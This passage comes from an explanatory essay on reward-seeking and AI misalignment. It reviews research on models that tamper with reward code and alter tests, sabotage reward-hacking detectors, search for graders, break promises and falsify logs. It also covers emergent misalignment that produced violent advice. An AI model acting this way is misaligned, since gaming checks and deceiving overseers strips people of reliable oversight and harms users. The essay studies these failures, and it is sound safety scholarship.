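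Turner objects that this argument treats reinforcement learning as producing reward maximisers by definition. The objection weakens the first step, but the rest of the argument is sound if tampering is possible and the agent pursues reward itself. Until training produces such an agent, the incentive to take over exists but no system acts on it, as with the recommender's incentive to make its users angry. Bengio and colleagues could answer that designers keep pushing their systems towards higher reward, so systems might at least drift towards acting on the incentive. Experiments can test how far they have drifted.

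### Two experiments at Anthropic

The best-known early test was *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. At first it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics, and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared finished. Then they gave it a task they hadn't trained it on, in which it could see and edit a mock-up of the code that computed its reward.

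Turner reports that the model changed the code in 8 of 33,000 trials, while the paper's main result is 45 of 32,768. Turner's number may come from a different version of the training, since the paper covers several. Both rates are far below 1%. In 7 of the 45 trials, the model also altered the tests that would have exposed the change.

Turner takes this as support for his view, since the model could see an obviously broken reward function and nearly always left it alone. Denison and colleagues stressed that the model tampered at all, because a comparison model that hadn't gone through the series never did so in 100,000 trials. The result counts against the idea that any model trained on reward will tamper with its reward at the first opportunity. It also shows that rewarding small cheats can make a much larger one slightly more likely. But the model was far less capable than current ones,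 so its restraint is weak evidence about how they would behave.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training where those cheats were possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When they asked it to help write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

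A desire for reward doesn't readily explain the sabotage, which brought the model no reward. The model seems more likely to have learned something broader about what sort of system it was. One of the remedies supports this. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it cheated as much as before, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Two models can therefore cheat in the same way, for the same reward, and develop different dispositions.

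### When a model writes about its reward

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Turner lists four things it could mean when a model writes "to get a higher reward, I should return the expected answers" there. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be repeating a phrase that AIs use in the texts it was trained on. It may want the reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Or it may value reward for its own sake, which is the only one of the four that his 2022 essay argued against.

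Such remarks do become more common as training goes on. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported this on OpenAI's alignment blog for o3, one of the company's reasoning models. They studied a part of its training that came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable. During this part, o3 reasoned more and more about how someone might be scoring or monitoring it, which they call "metagaming". The increase appeared in tests of both ability and alignment. Longer reasoning didn't explain it, since in one test metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

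The model also acted on such thoughts at times, for example by searching its files for a grader. Its rate of misaligned actions rose in some alignment tests and stayed about level in others, but successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout this part of the training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of MacDiarmid and colleagues' evaluations on the model and found no misaligned behaviour. Evidently, a model can think about graders without developing the broader misbehaviour. The comparison is imperfect, though, because o3 had hardly any successful cheating to generalise from.

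Later safety training had mixed effects. In a test where o3 could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have started to act well for good reasons, or it may only have stopped writing down its other reasons. In a test where a high score would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

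A simpler test gives the model an instruction that conflicts with a hint about reward. In one version, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicates that the grader rewards even ones. A late version of o3 decided in its reasoning to give an even number and answered 4. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tests many variations of this conflict. The late version followed the hint more often than either an early version or the released model. It would decode a hint written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable. Even when warned that humans would review its reasoning if it followed the hint, it sometimes convinced itself that the warning was a bluff and followed the hint anyway.

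In the discussion below that post, one reader argued that only a model interested in its immediate reward would cheat so openly, because a model with a hidden plan would avoid giving itself away. One of the researchers disagreed. He said that nothing in the model's training so far had punished it for looking misaligned, so a model with longer-term aims would have had little reason to hide, and a habit of going straight for reward could serve those aims well. He concluded that nobody can yet tell which kind of model this is. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

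### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One way round the problem of interpretation is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

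Telling a model what the grader likes works poorly because the model may recognise that it is being tested. In earlier trials, one model sided with users because it thought the graders would reward that. The researchers therefore trained each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that presented the grader's preferences as established fact. The documents never described how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

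A second problem is that a model might take the grader's preference as a clue to what users want. To prevent this, the documents also gave someone else the opposite preference. In one copy of the model, the grader liked single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership liked double ones. In another copy, it was the other way round. The measure is the difference between the copies:

gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the grader wants the opposite

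Here f is a feature of the model's output, such as single quotation marks. If 70% of the first copy's code and 20% of the second's used them, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed only the leadership's wishes would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of o3 saved at different points in the same capability training. On average over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, whether the other side was users, the leadership or a fictional European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those others against each other, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to authority generally.

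The next experiment used honesty in place of quotation marks. The model could finish a coding task only with a certain tool, and could get access to that tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while the leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership demanded finishing the task at any cost.

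| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief multiplied the late version's odds of breaking its promise by about 68, relative to the other copy, and the early version's by about 2. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave the same pattern.

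Two checks suggest that the method measures something real. Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat by altering test files. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second model, which learned the cheating less thoroughly, went from 2 points to 15. They also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. The method identified all three correctly on short coding tasks, but on three other tests the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that model's training, which is plausible but would be more convincing if they had results from a better-trained model.

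The results for o3 come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the model in ways the researchers didn't intend. This is less of a concern for the rise over training than for any single score, because the earlier and later versions were trained on the same documents.

The gap doesn't explain why the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses it to protect another goal. A third possibility is that o3 wants to "solve the task" and treats the grader as the best authority on what solving it means. Similarly, a student who follows the marking scheme in an exam, against her teacher's advice, may want the marks, the job they lead to, or just to get the answer right.

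### Have Turner's forecasts come true?

Neither forecast seems to have come true by early October 2026. The late version of o3 broke its promises often enough to pass the 70% threshold, and this tendency grew out of ordinary reinforcement learning. But breaking the promise completed the task, so the test set reward against honesty and the leadership's wishes, whereas Turner requires a choice between reward and completing the task. The model also did not tamper with the reward signal. The odd-number test comes closer to Turner's first condition, since the model failed the user's task to please a grader. But it is a single toy task, and the model followed the hint by giving a different answer, not by tampering with anything.

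Real incidents have come closer to meeting the third condition. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July seemed mainly motivated by finding out how an evaluation scored them. This suggests an interest in the scoring process, but it isn't a measured preference for reward over completing a task, and evaluation scores aren't necessarily used in training.

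Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion but doesn't settle the question. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. But a model can use information about its grader without having reward as its goal.

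Turner's criteria are demanding, and a system could be dangerous well before it met them. They fairly test his own claim, which was about valuing the reward signal itself, but they are poorly suited to testing Ngo and colleagues' worry. A model that did whatever its grader approved of would confirm that worry, even if it never touched the reward function.

### What to call the fault

A model that passes its tests by returning memorised answers could be acting on any of at least four motives, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which. These motives lead to different behaviour once circumstances change.

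| Why the model cheats | After someone repairs the tests | With no grader present |
|---|---|---|
| It has learned a trick that used to pay | It may go on trying the trick until training removes it | It may still use the trick |
| It wants to solve the task, and counts passing the tests as solving it | It solves the task properly if it can | It behaves much as before |
| It wants the grader's approval | It solves the task properly unless it finds another loophole | Nothing it wants is available, so its behaviour is hard to predict |
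| It uses approval to protect another goal | As in the row above | It is free to pursue the other goal |

A model's motive doesn't matter when judging whether a test result is valid. NIST, the American standards agency, points out that exploiting a loophole spoils a test whenever the solution violates the evaluator's intention, regardless of what the model understood. A score that came from memorised answers doesn't measure programming skill, and the evaluator can say so without knowing the model's motive.

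The motive matters for deciding whether the fault is outer or inner. If the model has only learned a trick, the grader rewarded the wrong thing, which is an outer failure. The failure is also outer if the model pursues approval and a careless grader approves memorised answers, because the model is then pursuing exactly what the reward encourages. If the model is protecting another goal, there is an inner failure as well, and fixing the tests will only hide that failure.

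The difficult case is a model that earns full reward throughout training by seeking approval from a grader that has never made a mistake. Whether it is inner-misaligned depends on what "the reward" means, as it did for Turner's sugar circuit. If "the reward" means the good code being rewarded, the model pursues a proxy, much as the CoinRun agent pursued the end of the level. But if it means the number the grader records, the model pursues the reward itself and is as well aligned with it as any system could be.

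Højmark and colleagues say that a model shouldn't count as aligned if it chooses to please its grader when it knows this conflicts with its developers' wishes. They judge a model by what its developers intended, so the broken promise is a fault whatever the motive. Turner once called the woman who turned down the electrode misaligned because she didn't pursue what her reward system scored. By the developers' intention, the late version of o3 is misaligned for the opposite reason, because it followed its scorer too closely.

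More training won't necessarily correct a model like that. A shorter account of the same research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), notes that a model that wants approval and a model that wants what its developers want can behave identically while a grader is watching. Both give the approved answer and receive the reward, so the learning rule has nothing to penalise in the first model. Better tests would make it a better programmer without changing its reason for programming well.

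## Can an artificial system be misaligned without maximising any reward?

OpenAI trained o3 on reward, but many automatic systems have no reward. For example, a programmer might write a greenhouse controller by hand that reads the soil moisture in each bed and opens or closes a valve. She meant it to water any bed below 30% moisture, but she typed "above" instead of "below", so it floods the wet beds and lets the plants in the dry ones die. The controller doesn't learn from the result or compute a score.

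Whether the controller is misaligned depends on the definition. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes three definitions from writers on the risks of advanced AI:

- Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective".
- Joe Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as "unintended behavior that arises specifically in virtue of problems with an AI system's objectives".
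- Leonard Dung counts a model as aligned if its goals, values or objective function correspond to the ones its designers want it to have. Any other model is misaligned.

*The technical alignment problem* paraphrases Paul Christiano's definition of an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its supervisor wants it to be trying to do at that moment. Under Byrnes's own definition, an AI is aligned if it has the motivations its designers had in mind, whatever those were.

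Experimenters often need a definition of misalignment that they can use to score transcripts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promotes illegal or unethical actions. Under this definition, an answer that merely expresses a desire for more power is not misaligned.

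| Definition | What it needs | Verdict on the greenhouse controller |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo and Bales | A goal | Misaligned only if "water the wet beds" counts as a goal |
| Carlsmith | Unintended behaviour caused by a faulty objective | Misaligned only if a faulty rule counts as a faulty objective |
| Dung | Nothing, if we read it literally | Misaligned |
| Christiano | Something the system is trying to do | Doesn't apply |
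| Byrnes | Motivations | Doesn't apply |
| Wang and colleagues | Harmful or unethical content | Not misaligned |

None of these definitions requires a reward. (Byrnes's *inner* and *outer* alignment do, because they compare a reward function with something else, but his general definition doesn't.) Most of them require a goal, or something like one, and the controller barely has one. Dung's definition doesn't require a goal, but only because it counts every model that isn't aligned as misaligned. Read literally, it would also count a controller with the correct rule as misaligned, since that controller has no goals or values either. Dung presumably had in mind systems that do have goals.

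The definitions also disagree about which wishes count. Suppose the programmer typed exactly the rule she meant, because she wrongly believed that tomatoes like wet soil. The controller does what she intended, but the plants still die, so it meets one standard, her intention for the rule, and fails another, her hope for the tomatoes.

If alignment doesn't depend on reward, a system should be able to maximise its reward or not, and be aligned or not, in any combination. Each combination has a plausible example:

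| | Does what its designers want | Does something they don't want |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises its reward | A repair robot with the right reward | The same robot with a slightly wrong reward |
| Doesn't maximise reward | A warehouse robot with a safety override | A language model trained on insecure code |

### A small credit for digging up the road

Suppose a city's robot repairs leaking water pipes, and its reward reflects how its work affects residents. During each minute in its depot, it has a 1% chance of getting a job. It then spends a minute with the road dug up, for a reward of -1, and a minute fixing the leak, for a reward of 100, before returning to the depot. A full round takes 102 minutes on average and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 a minute. No other behaviour would give a higher average, so if the robot maximises this reward, it does what the city wants.

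Suppose an engineer notices that the robot always digs up a road before it fixes a leak, and decides to encourage digging by changing the reward for a minute of open road from −1 to 1. A full round now earns 101, or about 0.99 a minute. But the robot can earn 1 a minute by digging up one road and leaving it open, so a robot that maximises the new reward never fixes another pipe. Under the city's original reward, it earns −1 a minute, the worst possible result.

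The numbers fit an example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), which has the same three situations but no robot. The failure is sudden, because the robot would still have done best by fixing pipes if the engineer had set the reward for open road at 0.9. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally for this example that, however slightly a reward confuses the means with the end, the best policy for that reward is the worst one for the people concerned if the prize is large enough and the chances to win it are rare enough.

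This mistake can also arise when developers learn a reward from people's choices, as they often do, because people choose things partly for what they lead to. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like their taste, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. A standard learning method doesn't distinguish between these two reasons.

Marklund and colleagues consider the case where people compare single steps and judge each one by its future benefits as well as its immediate reward. The method then learns a reward that equals the long-run value of each situation, apart from a constant. For the city's robot, having the road dug open is worth about 97 more than sitting in the depot, because a repair is only a minute away, and having just reached the leak is worth about 99 more than sitting in the depot. The learned reward would therefore treat a hole in the road as almost as good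 as a mended pipe. Mixing 3% of these values into an otherwise correct reward would be enough to leave the robot beside its hole, but 2% would not.

In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. In a 2018 study, an agent trained on a reward learned from people climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Reaching the top was a step towards the key, and the agent could collect the learned reward for it repeatedly.

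Marklund and colleagues think a task is vulnerable when its real goal can't be achieved often and a step towards that goal can be repeated easily, even though the step is worth little or nothing in itself. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist that treats compulsive handwashing. Resisting the urge for a minute is progress, so the learned reward function may assign it a positive value. But a cured patient stops coming, so the therapist could earn more reward by having patients repeat these one-minute efforts indefinitely than by curing them.

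Their theorem covers only the small example, and they admit that their definition of confusing means with ends is probably too strict for real learned rewards. A method from 1999 addresses part of the problem by letting a designer give credit for progress without changing which policy is best. Roughly, the robot would get credit when it opened the road and lose the same amount when it left, so standing beside the hole would earn nothing extra. This works for credit that someone adds on purpose, but it is harder to apply to a learned reward that has already mixed means and ends.

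The robot pursues its reward perfectly, so all the misalignment is between the reward and the city.

### When to stop shaping an agent's desires

The robot might have served the city better if it had been worse at maximising reward. Suppose it had come to care about fixing leaks before it tried leaving a road open, and its desires had then stopped changing. It would earn 0.99 a minute instead of 1 on the engineer's reward, but it would earn the city 0.97 a minute instead of −1.

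Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, generalises this idea to a future AI that learns somewhat like a brain. As in his earlier model of planning learners, a separate process, which he calls sculpting, would edit the AI's desires in response to reward. The longer sculpting runs, the more closely the AI's desires match its reward function, including the function's mistakes. For example, if the reward includes praise from humans, an over-sculpted AI might kidnap people's families to extort praise.

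The obvious answer is to stop sculpting at some point, while the AI keeps learning facts. But Byrnes doesn't think a simple time limit would work, because a bad desire can come first. He doubts that an AI would learn "don't mislead people" before it learned "don't get caught misleading people", since people show their annoyance only when they catch it. He discusses more selective ways of stopping:

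- Programmers could find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the AI, make it strongly desirable, and prevent later updates from weakening it.
- The AI could protect its own desires. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become someone who craves them.
- The reward could update some desires only in certain situations. Byrnes thinks human compassion works this way: people learn it from others who are physically present, and don't unlearn it when those people are out of sight.

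The woman who refuses the electrode fits the second of these. If she refuses because she knows it would change what she wants, she is deliberately keeping her desires under-sculpted. An AI could do the same, but whether that is good depends on which desires it has. If its desires are bad, it may avoid the experiences that would have corrected them.

Under-sculpting also makes the AI's final desires harder to predict than a maximiser's, because they depend on what it happened to learn first, whereas programmers can at least read a maximiser's reward function. Byrnes considers this a minor problem and worries more about how the AI would apply human concepts to new situations. Someone who wonders whether life in Nozick's experience machine counts as flourishing can think about it from several angles and notice how she feels. An AI without human drives would have only its learned associations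 with the word "flourishing", some of which would support a yes and others a no.

A commenter replied that models like Claude already reason sensibly about unusual cases, using moral intuitions they learned in training. Byrnes thinks such cases are less new than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He expects the failures to be blatant but admits he has no crisp argument for this. He offers no solution to the dilemma.

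His account also gives a simple way to distinguish two kinds of failure. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an AI's desires aren't updated enough, and specification gaming happens when updates make them worse. More training of the right sort helped the CoinRun agent, whereas more training on the engineer's reward would only have brought the repair robot closer to its hole.

### A brake that ignores reward

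A designer can also keep reward out of some decisions. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned its routes from reward, but a separate circuit cuts the power to its wheels whenever a person comes within a metre. When a worker steps in front of it, driving on would bring a reward of 10 for a prompt delivery, and stopping would bring only 2. The robot stops anyway, and would do so even if the reward for driving on were a million, because rewards don't affect the circuit. Mice have a similar inborn circuit that makes them run from a dark shape overhead.

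The robot as a whole doesn't maximise its reward, and its designers wanted it that way, so it would be perverse to call it misaligned for those 8 lost points. But under definitions that refer to trying or motivation, one of its parts may be misaligned. The learned planner may still have been "trying" to drive on, in which case the robot behaved well because an aligned part overruled a misaligned one.

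That matters if the planner keeps learning, because every stop reduces its reward and so gives it an incentive to avoid triggering the circuit. It could do this by keeping away from people, which would be fine, or by approaching them from the side where the sensor can't detect them. How well an override works also depends on its rule. If a shelf is about to fall on the robot and the worker, a circuit that always stops the robot may do more harm than one that lets it push him clear.

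### Harmful answers from insecure code

A system can go wrong more broadly without anyone rewarding it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for computer code with an answer that contained a security flaw. The training was supervised, so it made the model more likely to produce answers similar to those in the examples. The model didn't try out its own answers or receive a reward for them.

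The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity.

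Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that harmful answers made up 20% of the model's answers to eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% of its answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear in models trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as teaching material. The second comparison is more informative because the code was almost the same, but its author appeared to be a teacher showing students a security flaw rather than a programmer slipping one into a customer's program. The model seems to have learned from what the examples implied about their author.

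OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on reward before Betley and colleagues trained it on insecure code. That earlier reward can't explain on its own why the model turned harmful, because the comparison models had the same history and didn't. Treating the score in supervised training as a kind of reward doesn't explain it either. That score measured how well the model reproduced insecure code, and telling someone to electrocute himself didn't improve it.

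Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, reproduced the result and found that it didn't depend on training with code. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when they fine-tuned it on bad advice about any of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, but not when they fine-tuned it on good advice. Asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice began with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and forging banknotes. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning could also cause the misalignment if the grader rewarded wrong answers, so training with reward can produce it but isn't necessary.

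### Why would a narrow lesson spread?

To look for an explanation, Wang and colleagues broke the model's internal activity down into features that people can often interpret. One feature that grew stronger after the bad training seemed to represent a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give harmful answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. On this account, the model had learned during pretraining how unpleasant characters talk, and training on insecure code made it act like one of them.

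Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four other models to web documents containing stories about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning models on those documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on artificial questions and answers made from the same material did. So models may learn about villainous characters from such stories, but training in the form of answers seems necessary to make them behave like those characters.

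A rival explanation is that training on insecure code changes many internal connections at once, and some of them also happen to affect answers about other things. On this account, the model did not already contain a character for the training to bring out. Nadaf tested the two explanations on a smaller model. Before any bad training, he found a set of internal directions that distinguished reckless speakers from careful ones. Blocking these directions throughout the training reduced harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random set of the same size changed nothing.

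This favours the persona explanation, but the evidence has gaps. The block also stopped the model from learning the bad behaviour it was being taught, which may partly explain why it worked. And when Nadaf repeated the comparison with teaching material on this model, the result differed from GPT-4o's. The models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version 4.5% to 8.0%. His results come from one model, and Domingues and colleagues consider the question still open.

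A persona isn't necessarily a goal. A model that recommends robbing a bank in one conversation may not be working towards anything across conversations. It is still misaligned by Wang and colleagues' definition. To apply Ngo and Bales's definition or Christiano's, we would first need to know whether the model wants or is trying to do anything, and we can't learn that from its answers alone.

### Wrong aims and random mistakes

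A model might also give harmful answers just because it has become less capable. Fine-tuning can damage a model's abilities, and a model damaged this way can easily produce dangerous answers. Researchers usually guard against this by having a second model score each answer for coherence as well as harm, and by ignoring answers that make little sense.

Domingues and colleagues go further, using 3,202 test questions. They measure the model's abilities before and after fine-tuning, leave out questions on the subject of the training, and usually train a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers. The comparison models hardly became misaligned. Models with similar overall rates of harmful answers also differed in what they did wrong, so a single rate may not show whether a model has become, for example, deceptive or abusive.

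Even a capable system can fail without any consistent aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average result and the target, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose a greenhouse bed needs 10 litres of water a day.

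| Water the controller gives | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 litres | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 or 13 litres, at random | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 10 or 16 litres, at random | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues asked several 2025 models each question many times, usually at least 30. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were also more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

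Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest questions, although the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As the networks got bigger, their bias shrank faster than their variance. They seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Averaging many answers reduced the variance, but a system can't do this with actions it has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

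Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tasks all had clear targets, such as the right answer or code that passes its tests. They acknowledge that bias could dominate as models improve if the training objective is badly specified. They split bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from the one its designers intended. These correspond roughly to inner and outer misalignment. The repair robot beside its hole is an example of the second kind of bias. It does the wrong thing every time, and making it more capable wouldn't help.

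Bias is also different from misalignment. The controller that always gives 13 litres has no variance, but it has no wrong goal either, and a model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle may just have learned the wrong date. Conversely, an agent can pursue a bad goal consistently while varying its methods, as a burglar does when he tries a different window every night.

The model trained on insecure code is a good test of the distinction. Suppose a harmful answer scores 1, a harmless one scores 0, and the target is 0. If the model had a 20% chance of answering each question harmfully, its average score would be 0.2, its bias² 0.04 and its variance 0.16, so its error would be 80% incoherent. If it always gave a harmful answer to one question in five and never to the others, its overall rate of harmful answers would be the same, but none of its error would be incoherent.

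Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some questions draw misaligned answers more often than others, and that a model's internal activity before the fine-tuning partly predicts which ones will. So the true figure is probably below 80%. But even at 80%, the harmful answers would share themes of crime and domination, which random mistakes would be unlikely to do. A confused model might instead recommend a useless remedy or a pointless investment.

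### Are these just malfunctions?

The word "misaligned" is useful because it picks out systems that have a wrong goal and adapt their means to it, which makes them harder to predict and correct. It would add little if it covered every software bug, since engineers have long fixed bugs without asking whether the software had goals. If the greenhouse controller is misaligned merely because it is faulty, so is every calculator that rounds the wrong way. Carlsmith's definition seems designed to preserve this distinction, since it covers only behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Thorstad points out that even a definition in terms of goals can be too broad, because it would include an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea.

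The objection is right about the controller. A typing error makes it water the wet beds, which explains everything it does, and the programmer can correct the error by changing one word. Nothing in the rule suggests that the controller would find another way to flood the beds if she removed the valve. Calling it misaligned would only encourage people to look for an aim it doesn't have.

Calling the behaviour a bug is less convincing for the model trained on insecure code, because nothing in that model had broken down. The training made insecure code more likely, as intended, and the model still wrote clear and relevant answers, though some were vicious. A developer who thought the model was just bad at programming would have checked the code it wrote and missed its advice about electricity, but she would have had reason to test it on other subjects if she thought its character had changed.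 On the other hand, the model didn't resist correction as a system with a hidden goal might. When Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on about 200 harmless examples, the harmful answers disappeared.

Some systems pursue a wrong goal even though no reward trained them to. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, found that feedback can turn a language model into an optimiser while people are using it. Suppose a shop has a model write an advert each morning, shows it how many people clicked on the last one, and asks for a better one. Over a few weeks the adverts might become more and more lurid, although nobody has retrained the model or given it a reward. If modest adverts started to get more clicks, the model would switch to those.

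That model could count as misaligned even under the narrower definitions, provided the shop wanted satisfied customers and not clicks by any means. A program that inserted the word "shocking" into every advert because of a typo might annoy just as many customers, but it would keep doing so long after people had stopped clicking.
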